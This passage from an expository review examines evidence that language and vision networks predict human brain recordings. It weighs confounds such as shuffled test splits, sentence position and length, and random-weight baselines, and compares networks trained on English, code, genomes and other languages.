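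In a 2022 study, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes on the cortex to look for prediction in the timing of brain activity. They found that activity before a word begins carries information about a language model's vector for that word. The effect remained after they removed simple cues, such as which words tend to follow others. They concluded that the brain, like a language model, continually predicts upcoming words.

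### Prediction or generally useful features

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept the trend but explain it differently. To predict the next word well, a network has to pick up grammar, topic, what a pronoun refers to and much else. These features are useful for many language tasks, and a brain that understands language presumably needs them whether or not its aim is to predict words. On this account, language models predict brain activity well because they have found these features, and predicting words is just one way to find them.

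To test this, Antonello and Huth collected 97 sets of features from 14 sources, including language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech. Five people listened to about five hours of stories in a scanner, and the researchers measured how well each set of features predicted activity in the voxels that respond to language. The correlation between this brain score and next-word prediction was 0.85, much higher than in the earlier study.

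They then measured how general each set of features is. For each set, they compressed word vectors to the 20 numbers most useful for reconstructing it, then tested how well those numbers predicted each of the other sets. The limit of 20 keeps larger sets from scoring higher just because of their size. Generality correlated with the brain score at 0.86. One of these comparisons, how well the 20 numbers predict the features inside an English-to-German translation system, correlated with the brain score at 0.78 when used alone. The reasoning that infers from such a correlation that the brain aims to predict would also imply that people listen to English in order to translate it into German, but none of the five participants spoke fluent German.

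This doesn't establish that generality is the right explanation. The difference between 0.86 and 0.85 isn't significant, and many of the 97 sets are layers of the same networks, so they are far from independent. There is also some tension with Schrimpf and colleagues' finding that performance on no other language task was associated with high brain scores. But the two teams measured different things. Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether a network's features support judgements about sentences, while Antonello and Huth tested whether they predict the features of other networks. The German result still shows that next-word prediction isn't the only measure that rises with the brain score.

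Antonello and Huth also compared layers within a single network, the 12-layer transformer GPT-2 Small. Next-word prediction improves almost all the way to the last layer, but the brain score peaks at layer 9 and then drops steeply. Because this score is averaged across the cortex, it could hide a few regions that do represent predictions. They therefore fitted three encoding models: one with layer 9, one with layer 12 and one with both. Anything the joint model explains beyond the layer 9 model must come from layer 12. They found no significant contribution from layer 12 anywhere in the cortex.

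That is evidence against the idea that the brain holds a guess about the next word in the same form as GPT-2's last layer. It is weaker evidence about how the brain came to understand language, because a person could have learned by predicting words without the adult brain carrying a separate signal for each guess. Antonello and Huth consider this claim about learning too vague to test, and they don't count their results as evidence against prediction in general. They are also sceptical of what Goldstein and colleagues found before word onset, because a brain that tracks the topic for any purpose will carry some information about upcoming words.

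*Scale matters*, a study of language models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), partly supports their account. It used recordings from electrodes on the cortex of people listening to a 30-minute story. Larger models predicted the recordings better, in line with earlier fMRI studies, and trained models did better than untrained ones, fixed word vectors and features of the speech sounds. But the gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and one model with 66 billion did worse than some smaller ones. In larger models, the best-scoring layer also came earlier relative to the total number of layers. The researchers suggest that the early and middle layers build up general features and the later ones specialise in predicting words, so the layers that best predict words and those that best predict brain activity become further apart as models improve.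 This is roughly what one would expect if general features produce the scores. However, the gains could also have levelled off because half an hour of data is too little to show further improvement.

### Image captions and visual cortex

Language models can also predict activity in visual cortex. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings from eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Other people had written five short captions for each photograph. Doerig and colleagues fed these captions to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a single vector, and compared the vectors with the brain activity. Although MPNet received no images, its vectors matched activity across the higher visual areas, both in an encoding model and in RSA without fitted weights.

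The encoding model predicted brain activity with an accuracy close to the agreement between participants. It also made sensible predictions for sentences that described none of the photographs. It predicted more activity in areas known to respond most strongly to faces and bodies for a sentence about a smiling man, and in areas known to respond most strongly to places for a sentence about a landscape.

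In the higher visual areas, the full captions matched brain activity better than lists of object categories, the nouns or verbs alone, or an average of the vectors for the individual words. Something about the combination of words therefore matters, but it isn't grammar, because scrambling the word order hardly changed MPNet's vectors, which still correlated with the originals at 0.91.

Two features of the study may have raised the scores. MPNet's developers had trained it to give similar vectors to different captions of the same picture, partly on the collection the study's photographs came from. The participants also had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, and they may have silently described the pictures to remember them.

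Doerig and colleagues then trained a vision network to produce the caption vector from the photograph. This network matched higher visual areas better than an identical network trained to name the object categories. It also matched them better than 13 other networks in almost every comparison, although it was trained on only 48,000 images and the others on more than a million. It even matched them better than the caption vectors themselves, presumably because the visual cortex keeps details that captions leave out. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the visual system may convert visual input into a format similar to the caption vectors.

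MPNet can't play the same role as the visual cortex, however high its score. The visual cortex has to work out what is in a scene from light on the retina, while MPNet is given a description by a person who has already done that. Two systems can evidently arrange scenes in similar ways using quite different operations. The vision network is a better candidate for a functional analogy because it takes images as input, but its score is for a whole layer and doesn't identify any smaller part that does a particular job.

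### Predicting brain activity from single attention heads

The language studies have the same limitation. Schrimpf and colleagues note that it is unclear which parts of a language model correspond to which parts of the brain's language network. Kumar and colleagues tried to work this out for individual attention heads.

Kumar and colleagues first had to separate the heads from everything else in BERT. Every layer adds to each token's running vector, so by the later layers the vector contains both the word itself and whatever the earlier layers have contributed, and a good score for it doesn't show which step was responsible. They therefore took the output of each head just before the feed-forward network mixes the heads together, because the heads can't easily be separated afterwards. These outputs were very different from the running vectors, with an average correlation of practically zero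 over the course of the stories. Even so, the outputs of all the heads together predicted brain activity about as well as the running vectors did.

Each of the 63 participants heard about 13 minutes of stories. For each brain image, BERT received the words spoken during that image, plus those from the preceding 30 seconds as context. The regression also included nuisance variables: the number of words, the number of speech sounds, which speech sounds occurred, and whether there was silence. These variables accounted for activity that merely follows the pace and sound of speech, and the researchers left them out when they computed the score. This precaution was sensible because the overall size of the heads' outputs rises and falls with the pace of speech (r ≈ 0.8). The nuisance variables didn't include a word's position in its sentence.

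Kumar and colleagues scored each head by fitting one regression on the outputs of all 144 heads, then predicting brain activity using only the regression weights for that head. Ridge regression spreads weight among heads that carry the same information, so a head's score depends on which other heads are in the regression. The score doesn't measure how well the head would predict brain activity if fitted alone, or how much it adds beyond the other heads.

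The clearest result concerns look-back distance, the average number of tokens between a word and the earlier words from which a head draws information. Each small patch of cortex has a profile of 144 numbers, one for the size of the weights on each head. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variation in these profiles across the language areas, and one of them correlated with look-back distance (r = 0.65 across heads). Heads that look back further, in some cases over several sentences, had larger weights in prefrontal and left anterior temporal regions, while heads with a short look-back had larger weights in posterior temporal regions. This agrees with earlier evidence that some regions put language together over longer stretches than others.

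A head's layer explained much less. Its highest correlation was 0.45, with a pattern that accounts for well under 1% of the variation. But the division into heads does matter. When the researchers shuffled the fitted weights among the heads of each layer, the share of the variation that the two main patterns explained fell from 92% to 17%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether heads that carry more information about a grammatical relation predict a given brain region better. In the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, this was true for most of the relations tested. In posterior temporal cortex it was true for three, including the relation between a verb and its direct object, and in Broca's area for only one. Two regions in the middle of the prefrontal cortex showed practically no such correspondence, even though the heads predicted their activity too, so what these regions share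 with the heads is apparently not grammar in the traditional sense. The correspondences disappeared when the researchers shuffled the outputs among heads or used an untrained BERT.

Some heads might carry more information of every kind. That would produce correspondences with most relations at once, as in the angular gyrus, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the regions differ so much. The grammatical labels are also less certain than they seem, because the head that best encoded direct objects in these stories was in layer 6, while earlier work on other text identified one in layer 8. Kumar and colleagues also reduced a head's output to the one number that best tracked its relation, and even that number predicted brain activity better than a label marking where the relation occurs. The brain activity therefore seems to reflect more information than the relation itself. GPT-2 gave stronger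 correspondences than BERT, but they differed less between regions.

The grammatical correspondences offer some support for a functional analogy because they are partial evidence that an attention head and a brain region respond to the same things. Activity in the angular gyrus seems to vary with something that heads sensitive to direct objects also carry. Look-back distance is weak evidence about whether heads and brain regions also process that information in the same way, because how far back a system gathers information is part of how it processes its input. But a head gathers information by taking a weighted average of value vectors, and nothing in the recordings indicates that the prefrontal cortex does anything similar.

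Kumar and colleagues didn't measure what BERT's later layers do with a head's output or what other brain regions do with the activity of the angular gyrus, so they didn't test whether the two are used in the same way. Silencing the heads that predict brain activity well would begin to test this in BERT. Kumar and colleagues report no one-to-one mapping between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas, and write that the outputs of the heads are "not positioned to serve as mechanistic models of cortical language processing".

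## Confounds in language studies: leaking test data, word position and random weights

A language network can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with language. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and activity also changes with a sentence's length and its position in the passage. A network's activations contain some information about all of these. In the preprint *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured how much these confounds contribute to scores on the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. A larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), covers 45 networks.

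### Shuffled test splits

Most of the evidence concerns the recordings of people reading short passages in a scanner. One experiment used 384 sentences and another used 243, grouped into passages of three or four. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second pause.

A contiguous split holds out whole passages for testing. A shuffled split assigns single sentences to the training or test set at random, so a passage's second sentence may be in the test set while its first and third are in the training set. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues found seven later studies that did the same, and only one of the eight clearly reported using them.

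Suppose a reader grows drowsy during one passage and activity in some voxel falls for half a minute. The voxel's responses to the first three sentences will all be low, whatever the sentences mean. If a network represents all the sentences of a passage similarly, a regression fitted on the first and third will associate those representations with low activity and predict low activity for the second. The prediction will be right, although nothing in the network corresponds to drowsiness.

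To find out how much this leak is worth, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features with no linguistic content, which they call the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). Every sentence gets its own column in a table, with a 1 in that column and 0 in all the others. They then blur each 1 so that part of it spills into the columns of neighbouring sentences, but never across the boundary between two passages. With two passages, A and B, of four sentences each, three of the rows might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

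| Sentence | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The rows for A2 and A3 overlap, so a regression fitted on A3 also makes a prediction for A2. The row for B2 overlaps with neither. OASM is bound to fail with a contiguous split. If the researchers hold out passage B, its four columns are all zeros in the training data, so the regression has no basis for giving them any weight.

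With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity better than GPT2-xl in both experiments. Two models can have similar scores and still predict different parts of the activity, so Feghhi and colleagues also measured the overlap, using a method called variance partitioning. They fitted one regression on the language model's activations, one on the simple features and one on both together. The share of the language model's explained variance that the simple features account for is

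Ω = 1 − [*R*²(both) − *R*²(simple features)] / *R*²(language model)

If GPT2-xl explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 5%, and both together explain 6%, then GPT2-xl adds one percentage point to the simple features. That is a quarter of its own 4%. The simple features account for the other three quarters, so Ω is 75%. OASM accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-xl explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. In the 2026 analysis, the figure was over 80% for the two experiments combined, over 50% for the electrode recordings of people reading sentences, and nearly 100% for the scans of people listening to stories.

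Some of this overlap may still reflect language. Sentences in the same passage share a topic, and OASM groups them together whether the brain responds to that topic or its activity merely drifts. Shuffled splits cannot separate these two effects.

The leak also changes which layers seem most like the brain's language network. In GPT2-xl, the early and late layers scored highest and the middle layers lowest with shuffled splits, but the middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second. Hadidi and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the story recordings with two of three ways of pooling tokens. It did not appear in the electrode recordings, perhaps because electrical signals carry over less from one moment to the next than blood oxygen does.

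The inflation also occurs in other datasets. Binhuraib and colleagues found it in story recordings, where discarding the samples next to the boundary between training and test data lowered the scores further than contiguous splits alone did.

### Why a network with random weights scores above chance

Contiguous splits remove the leak, but an untrained GPT2-xl still predicts the passage recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken such scores as a sign that the transformer architecture itself contributes to the resemblance. Feghhi and colleagues traced them to the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, both of which random weights preserve.

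Information about sentence length enters the vectors through the first layer's feed-forward network. Random weights turn each token's vector into numbers that scatter evenly around zero. The GELU function then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, which makes the average positive (about 0.28 for inputs from a standard normal distribution). Every token's vector therefore gets a similar offset, whichever word it stands for. The researchers add up the token vectors to get one vector per sentence, so a sentence of 16 tokens has about twice the total offset of a sentence of eight, and a linear regression can recover the length.

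At its input, GPT-2 adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Training normally adjusts these position vectors. In an untrained network they are random, but they are the same for every passage. The last sentences of two passages occupy roughly the same positions, so the sums for the two sentences contain many of the same position vectors and resemble each other.

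Feghhi and colleagues then described each sentence with five numbers, four for its position in the passage and one for its length. A regression on these numbers predicted brain activity better than the untrained network did, and adding the network to the regression didn't improve the predictions. The five numbers accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. No voxel showed a significant contribution from the network after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

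They repeated the analysis with ten sets of random weights. In the first experiment, the best layer for six of the ten was the input layer, which comes before any attention head or feed-forward network, so neither component could have produced those scores. Hadidi and colleagues later found that position and word rate (the number of words per brain sample) account for over 98% of the untrained network's explained variance on each of the three datasets.

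Random weights can also preserve the identity of words. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, scanned 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* and held out whole ten-minute runs for testing. Untrained networks of every type predicted activity above chance. A list that gives each word a fixed random vector did as well as the best untrained network, with an average correlation of about 0.06. The word "planet" has the same random vector each time it occurs, so a regression can link that vector to the brain's usual response to the word. Untrained transformers did worse than the list because their random weights mix each word with its context, which only blurs the word's identity.

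Schrimpf's group has since changed its method but kept its interpretation. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), with Schrimpf as a senior author, report that holding out whole topics halves the raw score of trained networks on the passage data and reduces that of untrained networks even more. Untrained networks still score about half as high as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to how the architecture combines information across words. They also found that untrained transformers score higher with GPT-2-style position vectors than with a newer way of encoding position, and suggest that the networks are "possibly tracking evolving word positions".

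That finding fits the confound explanation at least as well, and AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report how much position and word rate would explain on their own. One of their five datasets could provide a cleaner test. It consists of isolated six-word sentences in random order, so the sentences don't differ in word count or in position within a passage.

### What the simple features leave for a trained network

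Position and length explain less of what a trained network predicts, so Feghhi and colleagues added more complex features one step at a time. They first added static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, and then vectors that distinguish a word's senses, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device. Finally, they added a representation of grammar, made by averaging GPT2-xl's activations over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words. All the figures below come from contiguous splits.

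| Features in the simpler model | Share of GPT2-xl's explained variance, first experiment | Share, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

These static vectors were averages over a transformer's activations, and the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they stand for, so the vectors could have reflected some processing of context. But the result hardly changed when they used GloVe, an older set of word vectors made without a transformer, and left the pronouns in place (85.4% and 90.1%). GPT2-xl explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in these noisy recordings, and the part of this that static vectors, position and length can't account for is less than 1% of the total variance.

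The 2026 analysis extends this to the other datasets. Position, word rate and GloVe accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-xl explained in the passage data. GloVe added nothing in the other two datasets. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the electrode recordings and nearly 100% in the story recordings. GPT2-xl made a significant further contribution in only 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. Three other language models gave similar results. The story figure is the least reliable, because GPT2-xl predicted those recordings so poorly that the denominator of Ω is close to zero. In the 2024 analysis, GPT2-xl predicted the story recordings no better than chance.

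Hadidi and colleagues also repeated the main comparisons between networks using contiguous splits and ridge regression. Among the 34 networks that take context into account, better next-word prediction was no longer significantly correlated with higher brain scores on any of the three datasets. For these recordings, this removes Schrimpf and colleagues' main evidence that prediction shapes language comprehension. The rankings of networks also no longer agreed across datasets.

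GPT-type networks, which read only from left to right, no longer scored consistently higher than networks like BERT, which also use later words. Part of their earlier advantage arose because Schrimpf and colleagues kept only the vector of the last token, which in the passage data is the full stop. In a left-to-right network, only that vector can contain information from the whole sentence, whereas BERT can spread this information over all the tokens. With last-token vectors, 51.1% of the comparisons on the passage data significantly favoured the GPT type, even with contiguous splits. With averages or sums over all tokens, fewer than 10% did.

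As in earlier work, networks that use context scored higher than static word vectors on all three datasets. But word position and word rate alone matched the static vectors on the passage data, rivalled the full networks on the electrode recordings and outperformed them on the stories. Networks with position vectors may therefore have scored higher partly because they can track word position, which static word vectors can't do.

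*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also casts doubt on prediction as the explanation. Across layers, its fMRI brain scores did not rise and fall with how unexpected each word was or with how much each layer compresses its information. The study suggests instead that networks and brains share stable information about word meanings.

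A high Ω also has a limitation, because the formula attributes all shared variance to the simpler features. If an attention head and a group of neurons both built up the meaning of a sentence word by word, activity in both would rise with word position, and a position feature would account for the rise. This is a realistic possibility for the electrode recordings, where activity at many sites increases over a sentence and earlier research linked the increase to the construction of meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the brain responses reflect position itself or linguistic content that varies with it. An Ω near 100% therefore means that the score doesn't show whether the processing of context is shared or different.

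Overfitting to noise may also lower GPT2-xl's score. Each of its layers has 1,600 activations, and the passage experiments supply only a few hundred sentences for fitting the regression weights. Ridge regression reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, so a set of five features has an advantage when both contain the same predictive information.

### Do the findings extend to larger datasets?

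Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the attention-head study by Kumar and colleagues, reviewed a 2025 preprint of the larger analysis in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). Nastase calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps but worries that readers will take it as a verdict on the whole field. Many laboratories had avoided the missteps. Caucheteux and King used contiguous splits, as did Kumar and colleagues, and Antonello and Huth tested on stories they had not used for fitting. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate.

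Nastase also argues that the three datasets are too unusual to settle general questions, because they are small and much of the material is short and artificial. In the passage experiments, the alternation between sentences and pauses could produce large swings in the signal that hide the response to the sentences' meaning. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores does appear in the larger datasets of Caucheteux and King and of Antonello and Huth.

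Nastase also objects to the choice of voxels. Following Schrimpf and colleagues, the re-analysis was limited to voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. These voxels may respond about equally to all sentences, while an encoding model can only predict differences in response between sentences. Position and word rate might predict responses unusually well in these voxels.

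Hadidi and colleagues concede much of this in the published article. They softened the title from a claim that illusions of alignment "emerge" from fragile methods to a claim that spurious alignment "can emerge". They now state that the study is not a "blanket critique of the field" and that its conclusions apply to the three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies on other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. They describe the results from other datasets on the link between next-word prediction and brain scores as mixed but leaning positive. They also list the restricted choice of voxels as a limitation. Two technical complaints no longer apply, since the final analysis standardises its features using the training data alone and no longer sets negative scores to zero voxel by voxel. But the analysis doesn't include any of the larger datasets that Nastase recommended.

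Binhuraib and colleagues found that GPT-2 and another language model predicted activity in the language network better than word rate or static word vectors did. This held in three sets of story recordings, one with about six hours per person, and their tests avoided shuffled splits. Word rate and word meaning are therefore unlikely to explain everything in richer data. However, they scored each set of features separately and didn't include position, so how much context contributes remains unclear. Position can matter in long stories too. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and excluded that stretch from testing.

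*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a much more negative result for three other collections of electrode and MEG recordings. Its controls included the network's own activations shifted in time, which keeps their smoothness but breaks their link with the words. The real activations did not beat both the controls and the simple baselines in any of the 414 comparisons. But only 35 of those comparisons showed a positive correlation with brain activity, so the analysis can't reveal much about why language models predict brain activity well elsewhere.

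### Consequences for claims about layers and heads

Given the reversal across layers, shuffled splits on the passage data cannot show which layer best matches the language network. The highest-scoring layer may be the one that represents neighbouring sentences most alike. Scores from untrained networks on the three datasets also do not support the idea that attention heads have a brain-like role before training.

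High scores from trained networks on these datasets are still evidence of shared information about words. In the first passage experiment, adding static word vectors to position and length roughly doubled the explained variance, from 1.5% to 2.9%. But a fixed list of vectors contains that information without any attention head. Heads add context, so evidence for a shared role has to come from what remains after accounting for static vectors. Here that is less than a fifth of the variance GPT2-xl explains. A head that carried only word identity and position would score nearly as high as one that had the same role as a brain region, so a high score is weak evidence of a shared role.

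The attention-head results of Kumar and colleagues are less vulnerable to these confounds. The study avoided shuffled splits and controlled for word rate. Its main evidence is that the grammatical correspondences differ between brain regions, and a confound that raised every head's score equally couldn't produce those differences.

Position might not affect every head equally, though. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, removed the position vectors from trained networks and found that the scores of single heads on the passage data fell. In GPT-type networks, some heads depended on position much more than others. Grammar and position are also hard to separate in English, where the direct object usually follows the verb and so tends to come late in the sentence. A head that carries information about direct objects may therefore also carry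 information about how far the sentence has progressed, and a region whose activity builds up over a sentence would seem to match the head.

Kumar and colleagues' comparison with an untrained BERT doesn't rule out a word's position in its sentence as the explanation. BERT's input began 30 seconds before each brain image, so its position vectors marked where a word fell in that window rather than in its sentence. A trained network can compute the position in the sentence from the words, but a network with random weights could not have supplied it. Adding this position to the nuisance variables would test the explanation on the existing recordings.

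## What changing a network's training does to its score

To find out how much of a score comes from learning, researchers change a network's training and keep its architecture the same. They can compare a trained network with an untrained copy that has random weights, using the same regression for both. They can also train copies of one architecture on different material, such as English stories and computer code, and score them all on the same brain recordings.

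### What random weights already supply

A random-weight twin isn't a measure of chance. The chance level is the score of features that have nothing to do with the stimuli, and it is around zero or slightly below. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, reports a score of −0.092 on recordings from visual cortex for a model that always predicted the average of its training data. (Holding out strong responses lowers the average of the rest, so the prediction is lowest where the response is highest.)

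A random-weight language model does much better than this because a good deal of it isn't random. Parra points out that its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was built from real text, that the model has information about word order, and that its attention heads mix each token with earlier ones. The regression then picks out whatever is useful, which in the passage recordings is mostly sentence position and length.

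The untrained twin's score reflects the combined contribution of the architecture and the regression. The difference between its score and the trained network's is only an estimate of what training adds, because training can also remove features that the regression would have used.

Ranking networks by how much training raises their scores can give a different order from ranking them by their final scores. Pasquiou and colleagues found that training raised the scores of GPT-2, BERT and the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. GPT-2 gained more from training than the LSTM did, but the trained LSTM predicted brain activity better in most of the language network.

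Several vision studies have found that networks with random weights score almost as well as trained ones. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare versions of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the inferior temporal cortex, and concluded that the architecture contributes more to the similarity than the learned weights do. In 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested dozens of very wide networks with random weights on recordings from monkeys and people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some of the convolutional networks scored nearly as well as classic pretrained ones. Width probably helps because a wide layer applies many different random filters, and the regression only has to find a combination that fits.

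*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes a search for architectures with high brain scores, which found networks that outscored pretrained classifiers even with random weights. Information about the brain therefore entered these networks through the search.

Other results suggest that training improves prediction, at least for later visual areas. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, found that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones. A doctoral thesis by Farahat (2025) reports that sufficiently complex random-weight networks predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex.

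Even in early visual cortex, how well random weights score can depend on a detail of the analysis. Leutenegger reported that an untrained network beat a trained one in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and later re-examined the result in two fMRI datasets. With ridge regression, the trained network scored higher in both. With RSA, 5 of 28 versions of the analysis in one dataset clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 clearly favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In the other dataset, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under the dataset's standard normalisation.

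The untrained network also won in the second dataset when Leutenegger left in the data a response pattern that all the images share. With that pattern present, the RDM mostly reflects how strongly each image drives V1, which depends on the image's contrast. The untrained network led by 0.116 in that case, but trailed by 0.009 after Leutenegger removed the differences in response strength. A simple model based only on local brightness and contrast outscored every network under ridge regression in both datasets. Random filters preserve contrast much as random language models preserve sentence length, so in both cases an untrained network can score well by passing on a basic property of the stimulus.

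### English, computer code, proteins and genomes

The cleanest comparison of training material in language is Parra's *Language, Not Code Abstraction*. Parra trained 25 networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, five on each of five collections of text: simple English stories, Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions in assembly and in machine code. All 25 shared a tokenizer and training procedure. Three untrained networks with random weights had the same architecture and tokenizer. The test sets for the passages and stories consisted of whole topics or stories. The scores below are raw correlations, averaged over all 12 layers.

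| Recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 243 sentences in passages | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, 1,000 isolated sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes on the cortex, sentences | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the passages and the isolated sentences, training on English raised the score, while networks trained on code scored about the same as networks with random weights. The difference between English and code is statistically significant on both, but the difference between English and random weights is not, because there were only three random-weight networks. Neither difference is significant on the stories or the electrode recordings.

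The isolated sentences don't differ in word count or in position within a passage, so neither can explain the score that the twin with random weights gets on them. That score is still 84% of the English-trained network's, perhaps because random weights preserve word identity.

The English-trained networks also had the highest RSA scores on the 243 sentences, peaking at 0.14, compared with 0.07 or less for the others. RSA involves no fitted regression here. But on a companion set of 384 sentences and on the electrode recordings, the networks trained on machine code had the highest RSA scores. If practice with abstract, nested structure were enough for a high score, Python should have helped most and machine code least, but this order didn't appear in any layer on any dataset.

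Parra's earlier study produced a larger contrast. Parra took three existing networks trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences and scored them on the same 243 sentences. None scored above 0.03, while the weakest text-trained network scored 0.23. These figures are correlations divided by a noise ceiling of 0.32, so the raw values are about 0.01 and 0.07. Parra concluded that brain scores are specific to networks trained on human language.

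The study doesn't establish this, because it didn't test the same networks with random weights. In the later study, random weights reached a raw correlation of 0.064 on these sentences. The two studies used different voxels and different ways of summarising a sentence, but if that figure carried over even roughly, random weights would have scored far higher than the protein networks and nearly as high as the weakest text-trained one. The low score after protein training may therefore mean that the training damaged features that random weights supply.

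Another problem is that Parra tested on a fifth of the sentences at a time without stating whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. If passages were split between the training and test sets, the leak would probably have favoured the text-trained networks, which represent sentences on the same topic similarly. Two of the three protein networks also encode word position differently from the text-trained networks they were compared with, but the third doesn't, and it scored no better.

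*Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* (2026) provides direct evidence that training on unsuitable material can lower a score below that of random weights. The researchers trained networks with GPT-2's architecture, each on 100 million tokens of a natural language, Python, the human genome, nested parentheses or scrambled English. They then froze everything except the token vectors at the input and trained those on English, so that every network had an English vocabulary. On the 384 sentences, this step multiplied the score of the genome networks by about 8.5, but they still did no better than random weights, so they must have scored far worse than random weights before it.

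On the 243 sentences, the same networks did gain from their original training. With English token vectors in place, the normalised scores of networks trained on nested parentheses typically exceeded those of networks with random weights by 0.135. The gain was 0.226 for networks trained on the genome and 0.343 for those trained on Python. The Python networks scored about as high as networks trained on natural languages, which seems to contradict Parra's finding that code adds nothing on these sentences.

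The English token vectors explain part of the disagreement. When Parra retrained only the token vectors of four code networks on English, their scores rose by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 after the same amount of further training on code. But the English step raised the scores of the Python networks in *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* by only 20% to 27%, so they must have scored fairly well without it. That paper also reports each network's best layer and doesn't state whether passages were kept together, whereas Parra averaged over layers and kept passages together. I would therefore give Parra's result more weight.

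### Training in different languages

*Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* tested networks trained on seven natural languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Russian). Once the networks had English token vectors, their original training language made no significant difference to how well they predicted the brains of people reading English. The researchers suggest that the score may track structure that all languages share, or that it may be too insensitive to support conclusions about human-like processing. They note that a person who reads Indonesian isn't processing English.

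In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a large effect of language. They used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and held out whole scanning runs for testing. They mainly compared two released language models with the same architecture and size. The scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling.

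| Network | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (about 90% English text) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese text) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Each language group was scanned at a different institution, so differences between the groups could come from the scanners. But within each group, Guo and colleagues compared both networks with the same recordings, and LLaMA-2 did better for English listeners while Baichuan2 did better for Chinese ones. Scanner quality can't produce that reversal. Other differences between the two models' training data might contribute, since the study used finished models instead of training its own.

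Language mattered much more here than in the other study. A more likely reason than the English token vectors is that random weights already scored high on the passage recordings, which left little room for the language of training to have an effect. Even after the English step, only the Arabic and English networks significantly outscored random weights on the 384 sentences. The English token vectors can't fully explain the difference, because networks trained on other languages scored only slightly lower without them.

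Guo and colleagues also found that the way a tokenizer divides words affects which layer scores best. In a multilingual network, the best layer was 1.8 layers later for Chinese listeners than for English listeners. The tokenizer divides a Chinese word into 2.4 tokens on average and an English word into 1.4, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 0.7 layers. A researcher who matched layers to stages of processing in the brain could therefore mistake an effect of the tokenizer for a difference between Chinese and English speakers.

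### How the score changes during training

Another approach is to follow one network through its training. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available versions saved during training, at eight sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used 34 versions, from random weights to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens. They averaged scores over five brain datasets and tested on topics or stories not used for fitting.

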